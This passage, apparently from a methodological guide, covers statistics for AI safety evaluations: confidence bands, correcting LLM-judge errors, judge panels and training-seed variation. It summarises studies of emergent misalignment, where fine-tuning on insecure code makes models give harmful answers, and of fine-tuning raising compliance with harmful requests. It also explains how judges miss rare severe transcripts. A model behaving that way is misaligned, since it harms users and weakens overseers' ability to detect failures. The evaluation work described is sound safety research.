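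Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fitted mixtures of beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to five answers per task. They then predicted the model's results over 60 attempts, such as how often it would succeed on all of them. The average error was 1.4 percentage points on 3,600 science questions, against 13.7 for the observed rates, and 4.8 against 12.9 on one collection of 30 maths problems. With 30 problems and five answers to each, the 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide. Direct estimates were more accurate when the prediction covered no more attempts than the number of answers collected.

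Predicting 60 attempts from five answers relies on the beta distributions having the right shape, since the data determine only five moments. Ye's results imply that without such an assumption, the data support only a lower bound on the share of prompts that can ever fail, because a prompt that has never failed may still fail one time in 10,000.

### Changes in wording

Rewording a prompt may also change the answer. The same statistics apply, with wordings replacing prompts and questions replacing repeated answers. If a developer tries 20 versions of an instruction on a few questions each, the observed scores will vary more than the true ones. Tironi and colleagues fitted their mixtures to results from different wordings of the instructions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test. With 300 observed answers, the estimated distribution of scores across wordings was off by 3.7 points on average, compared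 with 8.5 for an established method using the same data. Their model does not account for all the wordings sharing the same hard questions.

Recent measurements of wording effects vary widely. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score on MMLU, and all wording terms together for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. On 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark, the direct effect of wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, and most of it came from the judges. But Messing also cites work by Romanou and colleagues in which changes that preserved a prompt's meaning explained nearly half of the variance in performance. The studies changed different things and divided the variance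 differently, so neither result is a safe default for a new test.

Even a small wording effect matters in a large test, because it doesn't shrink as the number of questions grows. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is 1.1 points with 1,000 questions and 0.36 points with 10,000. The 1.4-point range across Messing's four wordings is close to the standard error for the smaller test but about four times that for the larger one. In Messing's simulations, the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals therefore fell as the number of questions increased.

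A developer can make a band account for variation in wording by writing a new paraphrase of the instructions for each prompt, so that each independent draw includes its own wording. If the prompts all share the same three or four wordings, the band is valid only for those wordings.

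## When the judge is wrong or inconsistent

The bands so far cover the distribution of the judge's scores, but a safety claim is about how severe the transcripts really are. To measure the difference, we need a reference score for each transcript, usually the score that careful human readers would agree on. In this section, F is the CDF of the reference scores and F_J is that of the judge's scores. F̂ is still the ECDF of the judge's scores, so the earlier bands contain F_J with 95% probability, but not necessarily F.

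Human readers are imperfect too. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges keep the same preference between two answers when the order is swapped (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*). Human annotators were inconsistent on about a third of pairs in complex tasks. The methods below treat the human score as the truth, which is reasonable only if several people have read the transcript carefully.

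### Random and systematic errors

Random errors spread out the scores and usually make the upper tail fatter. Suppose model A's sample shares were the true ones, and the judge gave 1 transcript in 100 a random score from 1 to 10, with each score equally likely. The share scoring 8 or more would rise from 0.6% to 0.9%, and the share scoring 10 would rise from zero to 0.1%. Harmless transcripts are so common that far more of them would move into the tail by mistake than severe ones would move out. Small errors matter much less. If the judge scored a tenth of transcripts one point too high and another tenth one point too low, the share scoring 8 or more would be 0.62%.

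Systematic errors can make the tail look thicker or thinner than it is. A judge that scored every severe transcript one point too low would put 0.2% of transcripts at 8 or more, because only the true 9s would still score that high. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models tend to avoid extreme categories when judging, which would make the tail look too thin.

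In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) measured a lopsided error of this kind. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, checked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge was wrong on 4.7% of verdicts, and nearly all its mistakes were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the items missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes.

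Running the same judge again wouldn't reveal such a bias, because it would probably make the same mistakes. Standard reliability coefficients don't either. Zhu calculated one that was 0.522 for the judge and 0.523 for a scorer that never erred, because it mostly reflects how much the answers differ from each other. To find out how often a judge is wrong, we need transcripts with known scores.

### A band for the worst case

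Suppose we know that the judge and the reference differ by more than η points on at most a share ρ of transcripts. (This ρ is unrelated to the intraclass correlation in the previous section.) We can then widen a KS band to cover the true curve:

- If a transcript's reference score is x or less, its judged score is x + η or less, unless it is one of the exceptions. Therefore F(x) ≤ F_J(x + η) + ρ.
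- If its judged score is x − η or less, its reference score is x or less, again with at most a share ρ of exceptions. Therefore F_J(x − η) − ρ ≤ F(x).
- The KS band keeps F_J within ε, its margin, of F̂ at every score.

Combining these gives:

F̂(x − η) − ε − ρ ≤ F(x) ≤ F̂(x + η) + ε + ρ

This holds for every x at once, with the same confidence as the original band, whichever transcripts the judge gets wrong.

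Suppose η = 1 and ρ = 3% for model A. The share of transcripts with a true score of 8 or more is 1 − F(7), which is at most 1 − F̂(6) + ε + ρ. The judge gave 1.2% of transcripts a score of 7 or more, and the one-sided ε is 3.9 points, so the upper limit is 1.2 + 3.9 + 3.0 = 8.1%. With a perfect judge, the limit would be 4.5%.

Replacing the KS margin with exact bounds at nine thresholds lowers the limit to 5.4%. Even an unlimited number of judged transcripts would only lower it to 4.2%, because most of what remains is judge error. In the worst case, all the exceptions are severe transcripts that the judge scored low, so for an upper limit on the tail, ρ only has to include transcripts that the judge underrates by more than η.

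#### Estimating ρ

In practice, we have to estimate ρ by having people score a random subset of the transcripts. Both this estimate and the band can be wrong, so they must share the permitted 5% chance of error. If each gets 2.5%, and people score 200 transcripts and find two that the judge underrated by more than one point, the upper bound on ρ is 3.6%. The nine-threshold bound on the share judged at 7 or more rises slightly, from 2.4% to 2.5%. Adding the two bounds gives 6.1%. If people found no such underrated transcripts among the 200, the total would be 4.3%.

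However, the 200 human scores alone would give a tighter bound. If one of those transcripts truly deserved an 8 or more, exact bounds at all nine thresholds would put the true share at no more than 3.6%. The worst-case band is more useful lower down the scale, where the tail shares are large compared with ρ. It can also help if ρ comes from an earlier and much larger study of the judge, but only if the judge is at least as accurate on the new model's transcripts as it was in that study.

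The limit of about 3/n from the section on narrower bands now applies to the human scores. If the judge always gives a 1 to some kind of transcript that deserves a 10, we will only discover it if a person reads one. So unless we assume something about what the judge misses, no valid method can routinely give a limit much below 3/m from m human-read transcripts, however many the judge has scored. For 200 human-read transcripts, that is 1.5%.

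### Correcting the tail share at each threshold

To get below that limit, we can treat the judge like a medical test with known error rates. At a given threshold, let t be the true positive rate, the share of truly severe transcripts that the judge flags. Let f be the false positive rate, the share of other transcripts that it flags by mistake. If the true tail share is q, the judge will flag a share p, where:

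p = tq + f(1 − q)

Solving for q gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published for disease screening in 1978:

q = (p − f) / (t − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language model judges. The paper's analysis implies that the judge overstates any tail share below f/(f + 1 − t), which is 2.9% when t = 90% and f = 0.3%. At those rates, the correction would lower model A's observed share from 0.6% to 0.33%.

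The correction is very sensitive to f. If f were zero, the corrected share would be 0.67%, and if f were 0.6%, it would be zero. Lee and colleagues' interval therefore includes the uncertainty in both error rates as well as in the judged share. Without small-sample adjustments, the variance is:

Var(q) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − q)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + q² t(1 − t)/m₁ ] / (t − f)²

Here n is the number of judged transcripts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled transcripts truly below and above the threshold. The next table uses this formula with a true share of 0.6%, a true positive rate of 90%, m₀ = 500 and m₁ = 50.

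| False positive rate | Share the judge flags | Flags that are false | 95% margin, 1,000 judged | 95% margin, unlimited judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.54% | 0% | ±0.5 points | ±0.06 points |
| 0.6% | 1.1% | 52% | ±1.1 points | ±0.75 points |
| 2% | 2.5% | 79% | ±1.8 points | ±1.4 points |
| 10% | 10.5% | 95% | ±4.0 points | ±3.3 points |

Once the false positive rate equals the tail share, the margin is larger than the share itself, and even unlimited judging doesn't change that. (The normal approximation is poor this close to zero, but it shows how quickly the uncertainty grows.)

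Good judges can have false positive rates well above 0.6%. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewer comments on scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2%. That rate is acceptable when measuring something common, but it is five times model A's tail share. Too few labels can also make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity (1 − f) was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

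#### An upper limit without the false positive rate

To claim that severe behaviour is rare, we don't need to estimate f. The judge flags at least a share tq of all transcripts, so q is at most p/t. We need only an upper limit for p and a lower limit for t.

Suppose a developer plants 50 severe transcripts and the judge flags all of them. If the permitted error is split equally between the two estimates, t is at least 92.9% and p is at most 1.3%. The true share at 8 or more is then at most 1.4%, slightly above the 1.2% limit for a perfect judge. If the judge had flagged only 45 of the 50, the limit would be 1.7%.

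This seems the best option when severe transcripts are too rare to find by random sampling. It avoids the 3/m limit only by assuming that the judge catches natural failures as reliably as planted ones, which is a strong assumption because people tend to write obvious examples.

#### Error rates that change between models

The judge's error rates also depend on the model under test. A judge is more likely to mistake a 7 for an 8 than a 1 for an 8, so its false positive rate at 8 will be higher for a model that produces many 7s.

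*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can reverse their ranking. Mistral Large judged biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The gap t − f was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is close to guessing. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. With separate error rates, the interval included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Developers should therefore measure the error rates on transcripts from the model they are testing.

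#### Noisy but Valid

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass/fail test of whether a model's failure rate is below some tolerance. The test converts the tolerance into the failure rate the judge would report for a model exactly at that tolerance, f + (t − f) × tolerance. It then lowers this figure to allow for uncertainty in t, f and the judged sample. The model passes if its judged failure rate is below the lowered figure.

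Their main simulations used 100 human labels, 10,000 judged transcripts and a tolerance of 25%. They also ran the test on toxic comments, hate speech and a dataset of safe and unsafe chatbot answers. Unsafe models passed about 5% of the time or less, as intended. Safe models passed more often than they did in a test using human labels alone if the judge was good, but less often if it was poor. The test would have done much better if they had known t and f exactly. They call this difference the "Oracle Gap".

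They also derive a condition for when the judge is worth using, and it becomes very strict for rare failures. Take a judge that catches 90% of failures:

- If the tolerance is 25% and the model really fails 20% of the time, the judge helps as long as its false positive rate is below about 11%.
- If the tolerance is 1% and the model really fails 0.6% of the time, the false positive rate must be below about 0.33%.

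In the second case, 100 random human labels would contain no failures 55% of the time, so t couldn't be estimated. Feng, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest exact binomial bounds for future versions.

### Combining many judged scores with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate t and f separately. It measures the judge's average error on a labelled subset and subtracts it:

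corrected share = judged share, all transcripts − (judged share − true share, labelled transcripts)

Suppose people label 200 of model A's transcripts and find one severe transcript that the judge missed and no false positives. The judged share in the subset is then 0.5 percentage points too low, so the corrected share is 0.6% + 0.5% = 1.1%, almost double the uncorrected estimate.

The judge can have any kind of bias, but the labelled transcripts must be a random sample of the ones being evaluated. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict the human scores poorly.

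Researchers disagree about whether PPI is better than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that PPI has a strictly smaller variance in large samples. Lee and colleagues object that PPI becomes biased when the labelled transcripts come from a different mix than the evaluated ones, whereas Rogan-Gladen stays valid if t and f are the same in both. This matters for safety tests because a developer may deliberately label more of the severe transcripts. But Fiedler's results show that t and f can vary a lot, so PPI with a random subset seems the safer default. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8, and its 95% interval didn't include the true difference.

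PPI can also correct a whole curve. We apply it to the share at or below each score and use Bonferroni's correction for the nine intervals. The corrected curve may decrease as the score rises, which a CDF can't do, but the limits are easy to fix because a lower limit at one score also applies at every higher score.

#### evalstats

Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies PPI to averages and to nine common statistical tests. Close agreement between judge and human doesn't remove the need for a correction. In the simulations behind the package, uncorrected tests on rating scales found nonexistent differences most often when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge with a small bias agrees closely with people, but its consistency makes the bias look like a real difference.

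One demonstration used 860 real essays on four topics. Six language models scored each essay, and their average agreed substantially with human raters. The averaged scores differed between topics by an amount that chance would produce about once in 5,000 tries, but human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference. Correcting the model scores with 30 human-scored essays per topic removed the difference. Across 300 different choices of those essays, the corrected test found a difference only 5% of the time.

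Arawjo also gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

effective labels = m / (1 − r²(1 − m/N))

Here m is the number of human labels, N is the total number of transcripts, and r is the correlation between the human scores and the judge's scores. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with an r² below 0.2 not worth using.

For a tail share, r is the correlation between the human's and the judge's verdicts on whether a transcript reaches the threshold. If the true share is 0.6% and the judge catches 90% of severe transcripts, r² is 0.42 with a false positive rate of 0.6% and 0.19 with a rate of 2%. With 1,000 transcripts, PPI would make 200 human labels worth about 300 in the first case and 235 in the second. PPI therefore helps only modestly in the tail, even with a judge that looks excellent by ordinary standards.

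Arawjo's recommended minimum of 30 human labels is meant for averages. If 0.6% of transcripts are severe, only about one in six samples of that size would contain one. If the judge agrees with every label, PPI makes no allowance for the judge's errors. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set, one false positive and one false negative. For a claim about rare failures, an exact bound on the number of missed transcripts is safer.

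### Removing the blur from the whole curve

If the judge's errors are random noise, we could try to recover the distribution of true scores from the distribution of observed scores, which is called deconvolution. The usual version assumes that the judge adds an error unrelated to the true score. A Fourier transform turns the blurring caused by these errors into multiplication, so dividing by the transform of the error distribution undoes it. *Uniform confidence bands in deconvolution with unknown error distribution* (2016) constructs bands for when the error distribution must also be estimated.

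Dividing by the error's transform magnifies sampling noise wherever that transform is close to zero. The assumption that errors are unrelated to the true score also fails on a ten-point scale, since a judge can't score a true 10 too high or a true 1 too low.

With whole-number scores, we can instead estimate a ten-by-ten table that gives the probability of each judged score for each true score, and then invert it. Suppose the judge scores 20% of transcripts one point too high and 20% one point too low, except at the ends of the scale. Inverting the table then magnifies some patterns of sampling noise by a factor of more than four, or about 40 if both figures are 25%. The worst pattern is a zigzag, in which every other score is too common. A CDF adds up the frequencies of neighbouring scores, so much of the zigzag cancels and the band is affected less.

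The larger problem is collecting enough labels. The table has 90 unknown probabilities, and estimating them requires labelled examples at every true score, including the rare 9s and 10s. Correcting one threshold at a time requires only two error rates for each, so it seems the better choice for severity scores.

### Repeated judgements and panels of judges

Averaging several judgements of the same transcript reduces random errors but not systematic ones, which even a perfectly consistent judge can make. The random part can be large. Feng, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the models they tested in 2025, gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Panels of several models improved performance by up to 15%. Having the judge write its own criteria first reduced contradictions between the two orders of presenting the answers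 by 16%.

Using different models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of K judges all have correlation c with each other, the variance of their average error is a single judge's error variance multiplied by c + (1 − c)/K. If c = 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the variance to 60% of a single judge's, and no number of judges can reduce it below 50%.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, measured how often the majority vote of a panel was wrong on five benchmarks:

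| Benchmark | Judges | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 6 | 19% |
| LLMEval² (prompt following) | 5 | 21% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 17 | 23% |
| Chatbot Arena (users' preferences) | 17 | 34% |
| LLMBar (instruction following) | 5 | 37% |

None of these tests measures the severity of misbehaviour, so the rates may not carry over to severity scores. Ba and colleagues explain shared errors by saying that models with similar training data and safety training can agree for the same wrong reason, and this probably applies to severity scores too.

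They also rank items by how likely the panel is to be wrong, using the judges' uncertainty and how much their verdicts change when the instructions or answer order change. Among the half of items with the lowest risk, the majority was wrong on only 6% of MMLU items but still on 24% of LLMBar items. A developer could use such a ranking to choose transcripts for people to reread. Those transcripts wouldn't be a random sample, so the developer would still need a separate random subset for PPI.

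The method of combining a panel's scores matters more for the tail than for an average. Suppose each of five independent judges notices a subtle kind of severe failure 40% of the time. A majority vote would catch only 32% of those failures, fewer than a single judge would. Flagging a transcript whenever any judge objects would catch 92%, but with up to five times as many false positives. Averaging, like voting, can hide a failure that only one judge notices, since one score of 8 and four scores of 2 average to 3.2. When missed failures are the main concern, it seems better to select transcripts by their highest score and have people check them.

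### Filtering answers with a calibrated cutoff

An unreliable judge can also be used to filter a model's answers. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, limit the CVaR of the human scores, meaning the average among the worst cases, by blocking any answer whose machine score is too high. Human scores determine the cutoff:

1. For each prompt in a random sample, generate many answers and obtain human and machine scores for all of them.
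2. For each possible cutoff, keep the answers whose machine scores are below it, and record the worst human score among them.
3. Compute an upper confidence limit on the CVaR of these worst scores across the prompts.
4. Choose the highest cutoff for which this limit, and the limit for every lower cutoff, stays within the target.

The model then generates answers until one has a machine score below the cutoff. If the machine's scores are poor, the method still keeps the CVaR within the target, but it has to reject more answers.

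In the experiment, LLaMA 2 7B generated 40 answers to each of 10,000 prompts likely to produce toxic text. The "human" scores came from an existing toxicity classifier, and the machine scores came from a version of it retrained on biased data. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. The team used 60% of the prompts to choose the cutoff and tested it on the rest.

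They compared three ways of computing the limit in step 3: the DKW inequality, the Berk-Jones statistic and a direct estimate of the CVaR. All three kept the toxicity of the worst answers within the target. The direct estimate led to the fewest rejected answers because it covers only one summary of the distribution, while the other two cover the whole distribution, but its guarantee holds only in large samples. Better agreement between the two sets of scores also reduced the number of rejected answers.

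The experiment leaves open how well the method would work for the rare failures in a safety claim. The most extreme summary it tested was the average of the worst 10% of cases, which is far less extreme. It also leaves open whether human scoring would be practical, because it avoided that cost. With up to 32 answers kept for each of 6,000 prompts, human annotators might have had to score up to 192,000 answers. They would have to score new answers if the prompts changed substantially, because the guarantee covers only prompts from the same distribution.

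## Training seeds as a source of variation

The training seed sets the starting values of any new weights and the order of the training data. Two training runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that behave differently. More transcripts and better judges make measurements of the model under test more accurate, but they don't show how the model would have behaved if the developer had trained it again.

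Whether variation between training seeds matters depends on the claim. "This model rarely helps with fraud" is about one set of weights, so other models the developer might have trained are irrelevant, because nobody will use them. "Fine-tuning on this dataset makes models misaligned" is about a recipe, so the sampled unit is the training run. The same goes for a claim that a safety-training method works, or an estimate of how many customers would get a dangerous model if they all fine-tuned on similar data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length guide, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". That is fair for a result about a recipe but not for one about a released model, because the run that produced the model is the whole population.

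### What a handful of runs can show

For a claim about a training recipe, the n in the earlier formulas is the number of runs, regardless of how many transcripts each run produced. Suppose a developer calls a run bad if its tail share is above some tolerance, and collects enough transcripts from each run to determine whether it is bad. The table gives the margin of a two-sided KS band for the distribution over runs, and the upper bound on the share of bad runs when no run in the sample is found to be bad.

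| Runs | KS margin | Upper bound on bad runs, none seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.71 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.41 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.29 | 14% |
| 185 | 0.10 (DKW) | 1.6% |

If a training recipe produces an unsafe model in 45% of runs, five runs with different seeds will still all be safe about one time in 20. Five safe runs therefore put the 95% upper confidence bound on the recipe's failure rate at about 45%. Getting that bound below 5% takes 59 runs, all of them safe. With a single safe run, the bound is 95%, even if the run is evaluated on ten million transcripts.

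These bounds assume nothing about how runs vary, so they are too pessimistic for a recipe whose runs closely resemble each other. But a developer can only learn that the runs are this similar by training more of them or by using evidence from similar recipes.

### Transcripts nested within runs

In this hypothetical example, a developer fine-tunes a model with five seeds and collects 1,000 transcripts from each run, drawing new prompts each time.

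| Run | Transcripts scoring 8 or more | Tail share | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 12 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 40 | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| All, pooled | 60 of 5,000 | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Each run's bound is valid for the model that run produced. If the developer had decided in advance to release run 3, 1.2% would be the right limit to report. The pooled bound isn't valid for the recipe, because it treats the 5,000 transcripts as independent when two-thirds of the severe ones came from run 5.

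To estimate the recipe's average tail share from R runs with m transcripts each, we can reuse the variance formula for repeated answers, with runs in place of prompts:

Var(average tail share) = B/R + W/(Rm)

B is the variance of the true tail share between runs, and W is the average variance of a single transcript's outcome within a run. In the example, the first term makes up about 96% of the total. The standard error is 0.73 percentage points, almost five times the 0.15 that the pooled calculation gives. Collecting ten times as many transcripts per run would lower it only to 0.71.

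An average also hides run 5, which may be the most important result. A better plot shows the five ECDFs as separate lines, each with its own band for the transcripts within that run, and marks the five tail shares beside them. A KS band for the distribution over runs would add little, since its margin is 56 percentage points. The exact binomial bound isn't much better. One of the five runs has a tail share above 2%, and the true share of such runs could be as high as 66%.

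*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a confidence interval for the mean shows how well we know the average run, not how much runs differ. To describe how much they differ, it suggests a tolerance interval, which contains a stated share of runs with a stated confidence. At 95% confidence, the highest tail share among five runs is an upper limit for only 55% of future runs. Covering 95% of future runs again takes 59 runs.

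If every run is evaluated on the same prompts, the choice of prompts adds an error that all the runs share. The pigeonhole bootstrap can resample runs and prompts separately, but five runs are too few to trust its results when one differs so much from the others.

### How far seeds differ in fine-tuning studies

Fine-tuning studies typically use between one and six seeds, mainly because of cost. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which compares cognitive biases across three seeds, notes that such comparisons are rare for large models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used five seeds for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters but only one for those with 70 billion. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeated its experiments with three seeds and reported the mean, which doesn't show the spread.

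Scores can vary widely between training seeds. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, with five seeds for each combination. They measured the share of 440 harmful requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. Random variation in the answers contributed to that range, but with the same 440 requests each time, this variation alone would probably produce a range of less than 5 points on average.

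The direction of the effect was much more stable. Fine-tuning substantially increased harmfulness in all four combinations. Five seeds may therefore be enough to show that a recipe usually makes a model less safe, even when they can't show by how much.

*ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish model with 151 million parameters. Three training runs of one recipe with different seeds failed 46, 30 and 59 items on the same identity test. Their helpfulness scores ranged from 75.2 to 81.2, nearly the same spread as the 75 to 82 range across the last 14 checkpoints from all recipes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the seed and removed randomness from the answers, and found that the variation from training was about twice the usual sampling error bar.

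Repeating only the fine-tuning would miss the variation between pretraining runs. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, attributed 49% of the variance in 150 models' average failure rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed.

Detecting small differences between recipes takes many seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that when results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, it takes 16 seeds per recipe to detect a 5-point gain, 44 to detect a 3-point gain, and 99 to detect a 2-point gain.

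### Emergent misalignment from seed to seed

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Their claim is about the training procedure, so its strength depends on how many training runs show the effect.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested for it in 12 open models, almost all with two seeds. For each seed, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table covers six of the models and shows how much lower the insecure copy scored, with p-values in brackets.

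| Model | First seed | Second seed | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (<0.001) | 4.42 (<0.001) | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (<0.001) | 1.21 (<0.001) | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (0.051) | 2.06 (<0.001) | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (0.205) | 2.29 (0.010) | Inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (0.192) | 1.00 (<0.001) | Inconsistent |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (0.057) | −0.37 (0.038) | None |

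Two of the 12 models showed a significant effect with both seeds, and three did with only one. But significance with only one seed doesn't establish that the seeds differ. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the cutoff on its first seed. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the standard errors implied by the p-values are so large that the two results are only about 0.7 standard errors apart. The seeds disagree most clearly for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which counts as having no effect. Its two results have opposite signs and are about 2.8 standard errors apart.

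Two seeds also give only a very imprecise estimate of the share of runs that become misaligned. If both runs become misaligned, the 95% lower bound on that share is 22%. If neither does, the 95% upper bound is 78%.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, because most models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. However, the right moment to stop can depend on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant effect was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so stopping both runs at step 24 would have been too late for the second. Developers would therefore have to test checkpoints in every run instead of fixing the number of steps in advance.

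In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, mixed insecure code with harmless chat data and trained three seeds for most mixtures. In ordinary tests, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time for mixtures of up to 90% insecure code. When they used the system prompt to request answers formatted as Python strings, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate mixture. To check that this wasn't noise, they used six seeds at three of the mixtures, and the 95% bootstrap intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

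The extra seeds were worthwhile, because a bootstrap over three runs is unreliable. If we draw three runs with replacement, we get the lowest one all three times in 1 of 27 samples, or 3.7%. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% at each end, so the interval for the mean runs from the lowest run to the highest. The range of three runs contains the population median only 75% of the time.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets, using one seed for each of the 104 combinations. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items. For 12 of the datasets, they also fine-tuned a control on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same seed. They argue that differences between a model and its control therefore can't come from training randomness. This seems too strong, because a different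 seed could change the size of the difference, as it did in Schreiber and Goldstein's comparisons. Averaging over 13 datasets should cancel out some of this noise, but a profile of one model fine-tuned on one dataset comes from a single run.

### Earlier bands over training runs

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, faced the same problem before language models became the focus. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) reported that 3 to 10 runs per task were usual. Five runs on each of about 50 Atari games took more than 1,000 days of GPU time.

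"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" reports results from training five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. It uses smaller samples of those runs to show what a typical paper would have reported. Median scores varied so much between samples that a reliable comparison needed 50 to 100 runs. One algorithm that had looked worse than another in published results was probably better.

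Their performance profile shows, for each score, the share of runs above it, averaged over the games. The bootstrap resamples runs separately within each game. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores, so the bands are fairly narrow. But the profile mixes differences between games with differences between runs, and its bands are pointwise.

Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for aggregate scores were too narrow with three runs but good with about 10. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, tested several ways of weighting the tasks and concluded that the intervals need at least 100 seeds per algorithm and task. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with 20 seeds per method, the 95% margin averaged about 40% of the mean score at three seeds and 22% at five. Small samples can also look more precise than they are.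 On two *CRAX* tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to agree.

#### Tuning curves

In 2023, Lourie, Cho and He built simultaneous bands for tuning curves. A tuning curve shows the best score a researcher can expect after trying k random settings of the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, each in a separate training run. If F is the CDF of the score from one run, the best score from k runs has the CDF F(y)^k, because it is at most y only if all k scores are. Raising the limits of a band for F to the power k therefore gives a band for the whole tuning curve.

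Lourie and colleagues compared two language models, DeBERTa and DeBERTaV3, using 48 runs of each and 80% bands. The bands did not overlap, which showed that DeBERTaV3 was better at every tuning budget the bands covered. To check coverage, they trained each model 1,024 times, fitted a smooth distribution to the scores and simulated new searches from it. The band they preferred, by Learned-Miller and DeStefano, achieved its nominal coverage. In a separate test with 50 tries, the coverage of bootstrap bands fell sharply further along the curve.

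Even these bands cover only a short stretch of the curve. They need about 6.25 runs per try, so 48 runs are enough for about eight tries. As with rare failures, the limit arises because 48 runs provide little information beyond the 92nd percentile of single runs, which is the median result of the best of eight runs.

Extending the curve requires an assumption about its shape. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) derived a formula for the distribution of the best scores, and the bands based on it remained informative beyond 48 tries. The formula assumes that seed noise is normal with constant variance near the best settings. They tested this assumption by retraining eight configurations of an image classifier 128 times each, and it held for the better configurations. There is less reason to expect it to hold for severe behaviour, since one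 seed may produce a misaligned model and the next may not.

#### Uptake

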